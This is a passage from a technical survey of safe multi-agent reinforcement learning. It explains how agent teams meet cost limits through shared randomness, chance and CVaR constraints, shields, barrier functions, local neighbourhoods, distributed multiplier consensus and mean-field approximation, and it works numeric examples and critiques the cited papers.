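If the agents lack only a way to correlate their choices, the direct remedy is to give them one. In Khan and Subramanian's 2025 paper, the team randomly draws a complete set of individual policies together before the first step. This makes the set of achievable occupation measures convex again. The individual policies can be deterministic because the shared draw supplies all the randomness the team needs. If there are finitely many possible observations, the team can do everything that could be done by a coordinator who sees only the information common to all agents and tells each one how to respond to its private observations.

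One agent can make the random draw and send the result to the others. Robots that can't communicate could carry the same list of random numbers, loaded before they set out.

A shared coin closes the duality gap, but the multiplier method must still find a policy that uses the coin correctly. In the matching game with equal multipliers, playing A on heads and B on tails earns the same penalised reward as always playing A together, so the penalised reward doesn't favour the feasible policy. Khan and Subramanian note in their 2023 paper that even with the correct multipliers, a policy that solves the penalised problem may break the limits. This remark doesn't depend on the faulty theorem. Single agents have the same difficulty, since both routes have equal penalised reward at the correct multiplier.

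One remedy is to save the policies from many rounds and draw one at random before each episode. A single agent can do this without coordination, but the agents in a team must all use policies from the same round. In the matching game, a joint draw from the last two rounds earns 1 and meets both limits on average. If the agents draw separately, they earn only $\frac12$. If the team keeps the policy from the last round, one agent breaks its limit in every episode.

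Policies that depend on time sometimes work as well as random ones. In Chen and colleagues' first example, suppose both agents play 1 at every step except the fourth, when both play 0. The fourth step has a discounted weight of $\gamma^3=\frac18$, which is just enough to satisfy the limit on the first cost. The team always matches and earns 2, so the gap of $\frac34$ disappears without any randomness. The original example excludes this solution only because its policies can't depend on time. Time-dependent policies can fail when the agents are out of sync, since two agents that alternate between A and B but are one step apart never match.

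Agorio and colleagues (2025) deliberately let the multipliers cycle instead of making them settle. This can work in the matching game because, as the table shows, the multipliers alternate between two pairs of values, and each pair determines the team's next action. If the agents keep updating the multipliers after training, the multipliers act as the shared clock, and the long-run averages meet both limits. However, all agents need the same up-to-date values, or one will play A while the other plays B. Cycling also suits only costs that average out over time. Two motors that take turns at heavy work may stay within their wear limits over a month, but if a motor overheats during its turn, it doesn't help that it was cool the day before.

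## Limits on average cost and limits at every step

A limit on expected cost allows even very bad episodes if they are rare enough. A team that causes a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and no cost in the other 99 meets a limit of 1, and so does a team that causes a cost of 1 in every episode. If a cost of 1 is a scratched package and a cost of 100 is an injured worker, most people would prefer the second team. MACPO's guarantee, where it holds, concerns expected cost, which is the same for both teams.

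Discounting further loosens the limit on late costs. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost at step 500 counts for only 0.0066 of its value. A team that causes a cost of 100 at step 500 of every episode has an expected discounted cost of 0.66, which is within a limit of 1. The first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight and the first 459 carry 99%, so later violations hardly affect whether the team meets the constraint.

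### Limiting how often and how badly

In *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang keep the multiplier method but change the cost it limits. Their motivating example is a group of buildings on one power network. Each building's controller tries to save energy while keeping the occupants comfortable, and together the buildings must keep the network's voltage within bounds. These agents have separate rewards, so they aren't a cooperative team, but the changes to the cost don't depend on the rewards, so they would work the same way with a common one.

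Let $v(s)$ be the violation in state $s$, which is positive when the state is unsafe and negative when it is safe with some margin. The usual method requires the discounted average of $v(s)$ to be at most zero. A network that spends half its time one volt above the bound and half its time one volt below meets this requirement, because the negative violations cancel the positive ones.

To limit how often violations happen, Tabas and colleagues use a cost of 1 whenever $v(s)\ge\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, where $\alpha$ is a tolerance. With the limit $d=\delta/(1-\gamma)$, any policy that meets it satisfies

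$$\Pr\big(v(s)\ge\alpha\big)\le\delta$$

This is a chance constraint, a bound on the probability of a violation. The proof is one line because the expected value of a cost that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.1$, the limit $d$ is 10.

This probability is the chance of a violation at a random time step, with early steps weighted more heavily by the discount, not the chance that an episode contains a violation. With $\delta=0.01$, a team meets the constraint even if it is safe for the first 459 steps and unsafe at every step after that. Tabas and colleagues therefore call this a near-term guarantee. A designer who cares about the share of episodes with a violation could instead count only the first violation in each episode, without discounting.

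Their extension to several constraints contains a mistake. They want to bound the probability of breaking at least one constraint, but their condition holds only when the state breaks all of them at once. If a team breaks one constraint 10% of the time and another during a different 10%, it breaks at least one 20% of the time, but the printed condition gives 0%. Replacing "all" with "at least one" fixes this.

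A chance constraint ignores severity, since a violation just above the tolerance costs as much as a disaster. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures severity as the average violation in the worst cases. At level $\beta=0.9$ it is the average over the worst tenth. Tabas and colleagues use a standard bound that holds for any threshold $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;v(s)-\alpha)\big]$$

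Suppose the violation is 0 in 90% of steps, 1 in 8% and 5 in 2%. The worst tenth of steps then averages $(8\times1+2\times5)/10=1.8$. With $\alpha=1$ the bound is exact, at $1+0.08/0.1=1.8$, but with $\alpha=3$ it is $3+0.04/0.1=3.4$. To apply the bound, the program sets the cost to $\max(0,v(s)-\alpha)$ and again sets $d=\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which keeps the CVaR at or below $\alpha+\delta/(1-\beta)$. The best $\alpha$ is the violation that the policy exceeds $1-\beta$ of the time. This value isn't known in advance, so Tabas and colleagues trained once with $\alpha=0$ and measured it.

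Both guarantees apply only once the team meets the new limit. Neither ensures that the multipliers can bring the team within that limit, and changing the cost doesn't remove the duality gap of independent agents.

### A critic that keeps up with the multiplier

A single critic for the penalised reward goes out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes. Feeding $\lambda$ to the critic as an extra input helps but doesn't ensure good predictions for new values of $\lambda$. Tabas and colleagues therefore train separate critics for reward and cost, as MAPPO-Lagrangian does, and call the combination a structured critic.

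They also calculate that, with one constraint, this can lower the mean squared error of the critic's one-step predictions by at most the variance of $\lambda$ times the average squared cost. If $\lambda$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the average squared cost is 4, the reduction is at most $0.25\times4=1$. A settled multiplier has almost no variance, so the benefit comes mostly early in training or when the multipliers oscillate.

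They tested both ideas on two agents moving in a plane. Each agent gets more reward the closer it is to its own landmark, and their four position coordinates must add up to zero or less. The landmarks lie outside the safe region, so the agents can't both reach them. In the chance-constraint test, with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1 and five training runs, the new cost brought the agents to a safe policy faster than the old one. The structured critic gave safer policies throughout training with either cost.

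In the CVaR test, the agents first learned to head for the landmarks and then to back off. The new cost brought the CVaR bound to its target. With the old cost, the agents ended up safer but received less reward, which Tabas and colleagues call overly conservative. Perhaps an average of zero was a stricter limit in this task than the CVaR limit they had chosen. The modified costs work as the theory predicts with two agents and one simple constraint, but this test doesn't show how they work in larger teams. Tabas and colleagues also leave open how the agents divide the loss of reward, since one may give up more than another to satisfy the common limit.

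### Peak limits

A state-wise, or peak, constraint must hold at every time step. In *CMIX*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2021) combine peak constraints with limits on average cost for a team that trains centrally and acts on local observations. They believe their method was the first to do this. *CMIX* changes the reward to account for peak violations, turns the problem into a max-min problem, and solves it by splitting the team's value function into parts for the individual agents. Two extra loss terms correct a bias in the solutions. *DePAint* handles both kinds of constraint without a central trainer.

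Liu and colleagues tested CMIX on a blocking game with travel costs and on routing in a large vehicle network. They report that it met both kinds of limit and did better than IQL, VDN and QMIX. Beating those three methods on safety shows little because they ignore limits, but Liu and colleagues also compared CMIX with a constrained version of IQL that they built.

Enforcing a peak limit through a penalty in the reward can still allow violations when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a shortcut earns 2 extra points and breaks the peak limit with probability 0.001. If the penalty for a violation is 1,000 points, the expected penalty is 1 point, so the shortcut still raises the expected reward. A larger penalty can rule out this shortcut, but not those with a small enough probability of violation. SafeDiSTL's running-maximum cost has a similar limitation, because it records the worst moment of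 each episode but the limit applies only to the average over episodes.

### Why a limit of zero is hard to learn

If costs can't be negative, setting $d=0$ should turn an average limit into a state-wise one, because the average is zero only if violations practically never happen. But the usual algorithms learn badly under such a limit.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives results for MACPO on StarCraft battles under different cost limits. With three marines and a limit of 1, MACPO won every battle after 5 million training steps, at an average cost of 0.27. With a limit of 0, it won none, at an average cost of 3. The cost seems to count lost units, since it equals the size of the team whenever MACPO lost every battle. Two other scenarios show the same pattern, but in a fourth MACPO won 99% of its battles even with a limit of 0. MACPO may have failed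 in the other three because losing any unit puts the team over a limit of 0. It may then use its updates for recovery steps, which ignore the reward, even though the team can only stop losing units by learning to win.

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem with the multiplier method. When the limit $d$ is 0, the excess $e=J_C$ is never negative, so the multiplier $\lambda$ can rise but never fall. In the earlier example of a very unsafe starting policy, $\lambda$ climbed to 70 and came back down slowly. With a limit of 0, it would reach 80 and stay there. The gradient of the penalty grows in proportion to $\lambda$, so any later violation causes a huge update and makes training unstable.

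Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the multiplier with a target. Their method, Def-MARL, rests on what optimisation textbooks call the epigraph form. They write it for a loss, but in terms of reward it asks for the largest target $z$ such that

$$\min_\pi\;\max\big\{v_{\max}(\pi),\;z-J_R(\pi)\big\}\le0$$

where $v_{\max}(\pi)$ is the worst violation at any step. The condition holds if some policy never breaks the constraint and earns at least $z$.

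Suppose a team has three policies. A fast one earns 10 with a worst violation of 0.5, a careful one earns 7 with $-0.1$, and an idle one earns 2 with $-0.3$. With a target of 8, the three policies score 0.5, 1 and 6. The lowest score is above zero, so the target is too high. With a target of 7, the careful policy scores $\max(-0.1,\,0)=0$, so 7 is the answer. The target $z$ is added to the reward term and doesn't multiply anything, so a large $z$ doesn't produce large gradients.

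The choice of the target $z$ affects safety, because at a target of 8 the unsafe fast policy has the lowest score. The agents learn during training how to act for many targets, and during operation they look for the best target that is still safe. The team's worst violation is the largest of its members' worst violations, so each agent can check its own part using what it senses and what its neighbours pass on.

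Zhang and colleagues assume identical agents with deterministic dynamics, a limited communication radius, and messages that can travel through several agents. The exact solution never breaks a constraint, but the neural networks only approximate it. They report that Def-MARL was as safe as the most cautious baseline and performed as well as the least cautious one in eight simulated tasks, with the same settings for every task. On small real quadcopters, Def-MARL completed two tasks with 100% safety and success. Controllers that planned ahead with a model of the dynamics either got stuck or behaved unsafely in the same tasks.

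### States that are already lost

Some states are safe now but make a later violation unavoidable. A car that drives at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash, so the rewards it earns from there on don't matter.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) address this problem by looking for a controlled invariant set, a set of states that the team can stay inside forever without breaking the constraint. Each agent has a safety policy for keeping the team safe, regardless of reward, and a task policy for earning reward.

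The program judges the safety policies by computing the worst violation that will follow each state, with later violations discounted. This discount is less harmful than the one on cost because the method depends only on the sign of the worst value, and a violation at step 500 still makes that value positive, though very small. With exact calculations, a late violation therefore counts as much as an early one, but a neural network may have trouble distinguishing such a small value from zero.

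The agents improve their safety policies one at a time, each treating the others' latest policies as fixed. With five agents and ten actions each, this means comparing 50 actions per state instead of 100,000 joint actions. Inside the current safe set, the agents then improve their task policies one at a time, choosing only among actions after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. Outside the set, every agent follows its safety policy. Each agent always has an allowed action in the safe set, because the safety policies never get worse and the agent can repeat its previous choice.

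Li and Azizan prove that this procedure, called multi-agent dual policy iteration, converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium. This is the same idea as the Nash policy of Alatur and colleagues, a feasible joint policy that no agent can improve by itself without breaking the shared constraint. The procedure uses no multipliers. The agents also don't need a shared source of randomness, because the constraint only removes dangerous joint actions, and when every agent sees the full state, some deterministic joint policy is optimal among the policies that remain.

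A generalised Nash equilibrium can still be worse than the best the team could do. Suppose two robots, A and B, share a power line that supplies 10 units, and each can use up to 7. The team earns a reward of 3 for each unit that A uses and 5 for each unit that B uses. If A uses 7 and B uses 3, the reward is 36. This is an equilibrium because B can't draw more without overloading the line, and the reward falls if A alone draws less. But the team would earn 44 if A used 3 and B used 7. The shared constraint causes this problem, since without it both robots would draw 7.

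The search for safe states can get stuck in the same way. Suppose two robots are carrying a load towards a wall, and the load stops in time only if both brake. If only one brakes, the load swings round and hits the wall. If the search starts from policies in which neither robot brakes, changing one robot's policy does not help, so the search may treat a state as unsafe even though the robots could avoid the wall by braking together.

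The theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions, exact calculations, and agents that see the full state. Li and Azizan extend it to random dynamics by requiring safety under every possible outcome. Their version for neural networks, MADAC, again uses a multiplier for each agent, because nobody can list the safe actions of a robot with continuous controls. They state that the convergence guarantee doesn't extend to MADAC.

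They compared MADAC with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated running robots with limits on speed and posture. Two to four agents controlled each robot's joints. In training curves averaged over five seeds, MADAC earned much more reward with as few violations or fewer. MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe on the simplest robot, while MACPO struggled to reach zero violations on any of them. Part of MADAC's advantage may come from its underlying algorithm, which learns repeatedly from stored data, whereas the other two use each batch only for the next update. On two robots, MADAC earned less than the same underlying algorithm without constraints, and on the four-legged one it earned about as much.

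### Shields and barrier functions

All the methods described so far leave safety to a learned policy. A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if it is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues note in their review that engineers usually build the shield before training starts, so it can guarantee safety during training as well as afterwards. Building it in advance requires expert knowledge of the system, and programs that build shields automatically don't scale well. Shielded agents may also get in each other's way or deadlock.

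Shielding is harder when agents act independently, for a reason similar to the problem with product policies. When robots A and B reach a doorway wide enough for only one, either can safely enter while the other waits, or both can wait. A central shield can allow all three combinations because it sees both actions. If each robot has its own shield and neither knows what the other will do, every combination of allowed actions must be safe. One robot's shield must therefore forbid it from entering, however urgent its task is. The shields could take turns allowing entry if both robots see the same clock, or let the robots negotiate if they can communicate.

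A control barrier function, used for systems that move continuously, is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. An action is allowed only if it makes the function fall no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. Suppose a robot controls its speed directly, the function is its distance from a wall in metres, and the multiple is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres away and up to 1 m/s when it is 2 metres away, so it never touches the wall. At every step, a safety filter usually solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed.

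This requires a model of the robot's motion, sensors that measure the distance, and a valid barrier function. A barrier function for a team is difficult to find by hand, so some recent methods learn it, including discrete graph control barrier function PPO (DGPPO), which Zhang, So and two colleagues published in 2025. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, point out that learning the function gives up the formal guarantee. They also cite a comparison in which DGPPO performed better than a hierarchical method that solves a quadratic program with an analytical barrier function at every step.

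### Keeping the team on a constraint manifold

Guo and colleagues try to keep both the guarantee and the performance. In their method, HMM, a learned policy based on MAPPO gives each agent a nearby target position every eight steps. A fixed controller then moves the agent towards that position and handles safety. The controller doesn't learn, so it doesn't add another changing component to the policy's environment.

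For each possible collision, the controller adds a variable $m\ge0$ for the room left before a violation, so that

$$v(s)+m=0,\qquad \dot m=\alpha(m)\,w$$

Here $w$ is an extra control that the program can set within bounds, and $\alpha(m)$ falls to zero as $m$ does. The smaller the room gets, the more slowly it can shrink, so it never runs out. The states and values of $m$ that satisfy the equation on the left form a surface called the constraint manifold. At each moment, the controller cancels the agent's drift away from the surface, corrects small numerical errors, and keeps the part of the planned movement that runs along the surface. It does this with an explicit formula and needs no quadratic program. Training took about 9 hours, compared with an estimated 137 hours for a version with barrier functions and a quadratic program.

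Guo and colleagues prove that a team that starts safe stays safe if certain assumptions hold. They assume that each agent's controls affect only its own motion, that the controller has a model of that motion, that each agent sees its neighbours' positions and velocities, and that the motors are strong enough to make the required correction. They also assume that an agent never has more constraints about to be broken than directions it controls. A robot on a flat floor controls two directions, for example, so it can deal with two neighbours at the limit but not three.

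The proof also requires each agent to know its neighbour's acceleration, which these assumptions don't provide. The safety distance between two agents grows with their closing speed, to leave room for braking, so its rate of change depends on the neighbour's acceleration. In most of the test tasks, the neighbour chooses its acceleration at the same moment as the agent acts, and the agent can't work it out from the neighbour's position and velocity. Each agent's safe action depends on what the other is about to do, as with the two cars at the junction.

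The measured safety is nevertheless high. The table gives the percentage of agents that stayed safe for the whole episode, then the percentage that also reached their goal.

| Task | No safety controller | Controller without learned targets | HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out over goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| Reach assigned goals | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
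| Form a line | 33.3 / 33.1 | 96.9 / 48.2 | 99.7 / 85.8 |
| Assigned goals, bicycle steering | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Drones, simple dynamics | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |
| Drones, full dynamics | 74.2 / 74.2 | 98.6 / 94.9 | 99.9 / 99.2 |

The middle column shows the drawback of a safety controller without coordination. When the agents had to spread out, almost all of them stayed safe, but about half never reached their goals. Learned targets prevented most of these failures in three tasks. With bicycle steering, a third of the agents still stayed safe without reaching their goals.

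These percentages are shares of agents, so with three agents per episode, a safe rate of 98.6% means that up to 4.3% of episodes contained a violation. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to discrete time steps, errors in estimating the neighbours' states, agents being surrounded by too many neighbours, and each agent considering only its three nearest neighbours or obstacles.

They report that HMM was safer and more successful in all six tasks than DGPPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and methods with a penalty in the reward. HMM has the advantage of a model of the agents' motion and a hand-written collision rule, which Lagrangian methods don't need. It is less suitable for tasks that involve physical contact, such as moving an object. When three robots push one load, each robot's controls affect the load and through it the other two robots, which violates the theorem's assumption that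 the agents move independently.

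## Large teams and learning without a central trainer

HMM's controller considers only an agent's three nearest neighbours or obstacles, so the computation per agent doesn't increase as the team grows. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train the whole team together, which gets harder with more agents.

The central critics take in information about every agent. If each agent's observation has 20 numbers, the critic has 60 inputs for three agents and 2,000 for 100. The number of possible joint states grows much faster. If each agent can be in ten states, three agents have 1,000 joint states and 100 agents have $10^{100}$.

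The agents also update in turn, so 100 agents need 100 consecutive updates per round. In *B2MAPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that this slows training and update agents in batches instead. The noise from multiplying probability ratios also grows with team size. If every ratio is 1.2, the last agent's weight rises from about 5 in a team of ten to about 70 million in a team of 100.

With per-agent limits, the number of multipliers also grows with the team, so a thousand robots with three limits each need 3,000 multipliers. A shared limit avoids this growth, but someone has to measure the team's total cost.

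Finally, each agent's share of the trust region shrinks as the team grows, because MACPO's cost lemma limits the sum of the agents' divergences. In the earlier example, one agent could use the whole allowance to raise an action's probability from 50% to 50.4%. If 100 agents divide that allowance equally, each can only reach 50.04%, which slows learning. The practical version of MACPO avoids this slowdown by giving every agent the same fixed radius. With the radius of 0.0065 that Gu and colleagues used for their walking robots, the team's total divergence can reach 0.026 with four agents and 0.65 with 100.

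### Using only nearby agents

In many large systems, distant agents hardly affect each other. A traffic light affects traffic at the next junction but has very little effect across the city. Suppose we draw a network that links agents that affect each other directly. An agent's κ-hop neighbourhood contains every agent within κ links, including the agent itself. On a line, the 3-hop neighbourhood has at most 7 agents, whether the team has 10 or 10,000. On a square grid, it has at most 25.

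A κ-hop policy chooses an agent's action using only the states of agents within κ hops of it in the network. Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, point out that replacing the more distant agents' states with arbitrary fixed values turns any policy into a κ-hop policy. The size of the resulting change in the policy depends on how much those states affected the agent's choice of action.

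The usual assumption is that influence decays exponentially with distance. Let $Q^i$ be the expected future reward or cost of agent $i$. If two situations are identical within agent $i$'s κ-hop neighbourhood and differ only outside it, the assumption requires

$$|Q^i(s,\mathbf a)-Q^i(s',\mathbf a')|\le c\,\varphi^{\kappa+1},\qquad 0<\varphi<1$$

for some constant $c$. With $\varphi=0.5$ and $\kappa=3$, ignoring distant agents causes an error of at most $0.06c$. With $\varphi=0.9$, the bound is $0.66c$, and the neighbourhood would need a radius of 21 links to bring it below $0.1c$.

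In *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to MAPPO-Lagrangian. They make two assumptions about how correlations decay with distance and use them to bound the error from computing an agent's advantage within its neighbourhood. Combining this bound with the trust region bound gives each agent a local objective. They prove that agents optimising κ-hop policies one after another can improve the team's reward and meet their safety constraints.

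The implemented algorithm, Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian, is a practical approximation of this procedure. It reduces the information each agent needs, but agents still update in sequence, and the sequence gets longer as the team grows. In principle, agents whose neighbourhoods don't overlap could update at the same time. On a line with $\kappa=3$, agents seven places apart have no neighbours in common, so seven turns would be enough for any number of agents.

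Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks with simulated robots. Performance improved considerably once κ was at least 3, and in some tasks it came close to or exceeded that of ordinary MAPPO-Lagrangian. This suggests that agents can learn these tasks without a global state, but the teams were small. In one task, four agents each control two joints of a four-legged robot. If κ counts links between agents, a radius of 3 covers the whole team, because agents in a connected network of four are at most three links apart. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about teams of hundreds, for which the method would be most useful.

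### When does influence fade?

Whether distant agents matter depends on the policies as well as the environment. In a queue of cars, for example, a disturbance passes all the way back if drivers brake whenever the car in front brakes, but drivers who keep a long gap absorb it. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a condition that depends on the policy. It describes the influence between agents with a matrix $H$ and proves that this influence decays exponentially with distance if the spectral radius of $H$ is below 1, so that repeated multiplication by $H$ shrinks any vector towards zero.

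Older tests, which bound a norm of the matrix, can reject systems that pass this one. Suppose agent 2 affects agent 1 with strength 2, while agent 1 affects agent 2 with strength 0.1. The system fails a test that requires every row sum to be below 1, because the first strength is already 2. But an effect that travels from one agent to the other and back is multiplied by $2\times0.1=0.2$, so it fades quickly.

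Chakraborty and colleagues also show that making policies more random can make influence more local, at some loss of reward. For a team with safety constraints, this can be a bad trade. Suppose a robot chooses between braking and driving on, and braking is worth 1 more. Under a common rule in which a temperature sets how random the choice is, the robot brakes 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 but only 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. The paper's results cover reward but not cost limits.

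Dai and colleagues get a weaker kind of decay from discounting. In their model, an agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' current states, and its policy can respond to agents up to $\kappa_p$ links away. Influence therefore needs several time steps to cross the network, and later rewards and costs count for less. The resulting error is of order

$$\gamma^{(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p}$$

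where κ sets how far away an agent still takes rewards and costs into account. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\kappa=3$ and $\kappa_p=1$, this factor is 0.96, so the bound is hardly better than with no neighbourhood at all. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes a radius of about 230 links. The method may work well with a smaller radius if influence also weakens along the way, but this bound doesn't show it.

Local information causes another problem when the team shares one limit. Suppose 100 robots draw power from a line that can supply 50 of them at once. A robot that sees only six neighbours can't tell whether the line is overloaded, and a distant robot contributes as much to the overload as a neighbour does. The decay assumption therefore fails even if the robots never meet. A limit on the sum of the agents' individual costs is easier to handle, because each agent can estimate the nearby effects of its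 action and needs only the common multiplier from the rest of the team.

### Agreeing on a multiplier

The distributed primal-dual method of Kahe and Kebriaei lets agents find that multiplier without a central trainer. Each agent measures its own cost and keeps its own estimate of the multiplier. In every round, it replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates, then adjusts the result according to its own excess:

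$$\lambda^i\leftarrow\Big[\sum_j w_{ij}\lambda^j+\eta\,(J_C^i-d)\Big]_+$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ come from the communication network. Each agent's incoming weights sum to 1, as do its outgoing weights, so averaging brings the estimates closer together without changing their mean.

Suppose the limit on average cost is 3 and three agents have costs of 5, 1 and 0. The average is 2, so the team is 1 below its limit, but no agent knows this. If all three estimates start at 1 and $\eta=0.1$, they become 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.9, which is what a central trainer would calculate from the team's excess of $-1$. The next exchange of messages moves the three estimates closer together.

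This doesn't hold exactly near zero. If the estimates start at 0, the first agent moves to 0.2, while the others stay at 0 because multipliers can't be negative. The mean rises to about 0.07 although the team is within its limit. If all three agents average equally in every round and their costs don't change, the mean settles at 0.1, whereas the central trainer's multiplier would be 0. The error is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. In Kahe and Kebriaei's theory, $\eta$ shrinks towards zero and the error disappears, but with a fixed $\eta$ the team would stay a little too cautious.

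The agents also average the weights of their critics. The critics can safely become identical because they are all meant to predict the same quantity, the team's penalised future cost. The policies can remain different. Kahe and Kebriaei use three learning rates, fastest for the critics and slowest for the multipliers, so that each part can adapt before the slower parts change much. They prove that the multiplier estimates come to agree and that the policies converge to an equilibrium.

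Agreeing on a multiplier doesn't close the duality gap. Kahe and Kebriaei acknowledge the gap but solve the multiplier problem because it suits distributed learning.

Consensus also takes longer in large networks. Suppose the agents form a ring and each averages its estimate equally with those of its two neighbours. Ten agents need about 17 exchanges to reduce their disagreement to a tenth, while 100 agents need about 1,750. Adding links speeds this up but requires more messages. Each agent still needs the full state and everyone's actions, so removing the central trainer doesn't reduce the input to the critics.

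Averaging recovers the team's total cost only if that total is a sum of costs that individual agents can measure. If three robots scratch a load they are carrying together and none of them can detect the scratch, they cannot learn of the cost by exchanging messages.

### Agreeing on a policy

Some methods make the agents agree on policy parameters as well. Safe Dec-PG (Lu et al., 2021) is an early example, and *DePAint* follows the same approach. Each agent keeps its own copy $\theta_i$ of the policy parameters, improves it using its own data, and averages it with its neighbours' copies. All the copies must end up equal.

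Simple averaging converges slowly because each agent's own data keep pulling its copy away from the others. DePAint therefore uses gradient tracking, in which each agent also keeps an estimate of the team's average gradient and follows it.

Gu and colleagues object that this kind of consensus forces neighbouring agents to share parameters. In the earlier doorway example, the team earns 1 if one robot always enters and the other always waits. If both robots follow the same policy and see the same thing, the best they can do is each enter with probability 0.25, which earns 0.25 on average.

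The objection is weaker if the shared parameters include a separate policy for each agent, or if the policy receives the agent's identity as an input. The robots can then hold identical parameters and still behave differently. But separate policies make every message longer as the team grows, and one network for all agents has to learn every role. Kahe and Kebriaei describe the earlier consensus approach as assuming homogeneous agents, for which sharing a policy makes more sense.

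Agents can avoid the problem by agreeing only on predictions, as in Kahe and Kebriaei's method. *Networked Multiagent Safe Reinforcement Learning for Low-carbon Demand Management in Distribution Network* (2023) takes a similar approach to constrained policy optimisation. Its agents, which manage electricity demand, each estimate the value of the global state and communicate over a network to agree on these estimates. Each agent then uses them to improve its own policy.

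Dai and colleagues instead have each agent estimate the other agents' parameters and multipliers, because an agent's policy may depend on its neighbours' parameters. The agents update these estimates with a protocol called push-sum, which works even if links go in only one direction and change over time. Each sender divides a number equally among its receivers and does the same with a second number that starts at 1 for every agent. Dividing the first total an agent receives by the second corrects for some agents receiving more messages than others.

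This lets agents have different policies, but the amount each agent stores still grows with team size. With 1,000 teammates and 5,000 parameters per policy, an agent that keeps an estimate for each teammate stores about 5 million numbers.

Safe Dec-PG and its successors are designed to find a first-order stationary point, where no small change in the policy noticeably raises the penalised reward and no small change in the multipliers noticeably lowers it. The policy may still be far from the best one. Dai and colleagues note that finding the global optimum is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it is unlikely to exist.

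Ying and colleagues combine the multiplier method with κ-hop policies and prove how many samples are enough to get close to a stationary point. Halving the remaining error takes about eleven times as many samples. More samples can't reduce the further error from the limited neighbourhood, but that error shrinks exponentially as κ grows.

### Replacing many agents with their average

Mean-field control extends the count-based methods of Kumar and Ling by assuming an infinite fleet of similar vehicles, so that random differences between them cancel exactly. The fleet then behaves like one representative agent whose rewards, costs and movements depend on the distribution of the population.

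Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, study how well this works for a finite team with a limit on its average cost. If each agent has $|X|$ possible states and $|U|$ possible actions, they find an error of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|X|}+\sqrt{|U|}}{\sqrt n}$$

for a team of $n$ agents. Quadrupling the team halves the error, so this is the rare method that becomes more accurate as the team grows. For Kumar's fleet of 8,000 taxis in 81 zones, and with 81 possible destinations as the actions, the expression is about 0.2, before multiplying by constants that can be large. If rewards, costs and movements don't depend on the distribution of actions, the second square root disappears and the value falls to 0.1.

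A policy that is safe for an infinite fleet can be unsafe for a finite one because the share of vehicles in a zone varies randomly in a finite fleet. Suppose each vehicle independently enters a zone with probability 0.2, and the zone has room for 20% of the fleet. In an infinite fleet, exactly 20% enter and the zone is never overfull. With 100 vehicles, the number that enter fluctuates by about 4 around 20, so on average about 1.6 vehicles are over capacity. With 10,000 vehicles, about 16 are over capacity on average, which reduces the excess from about 1.6% of the fleet to 0.16%.

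Mondal and colleagues therefore tighten the cost limit in the infinite-agent problem from $d$ to $d-G_C$, where the margin $G_C$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. They prove that the resulting policy keeps the finite team's expected cost within the original limit.

This policy's reward can be far below the best that the finite team can earn, although their theorem states that the two are close. Suppose identical robots each choose once between a fast traffic rule and a slow one. If a share $p$ of them follows the fast rule, the average reward is $p$ and the average cost is $0.2p+4p(1-p)$, where the last term comes from collisions between robots that follow different rules. With a limit of 0.2, all of them can use the fast rule and earn 1. If we tighten the limit even slightly, a team that uses only the fast rule exceeds it, and switching a few robots to the slow rule raises the cost further.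 Fewer than 5% of the robots can then use the fast rule, so the reward falls below 0.05. This happens in larger fleets too, because the amount by which the limit is tightened never reaches zero.

Independent agents' inability to mix joint policies is again the problem. The argument for the theorem works only if tightening the limit by a small amount lowers the best reward by a small amount. This holds if the fleet can toss one coin for everyone and occasionally use the slow rule together, but not in general without the coin. The safety half of the theorem doesn't depend on this step.

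Another condition is very restrictive when $\gamma$ is near 1. The theorem requires $\gamma S_P<1$, with

$$S_P=1+2L_P+L_Q(1+L_P)$$

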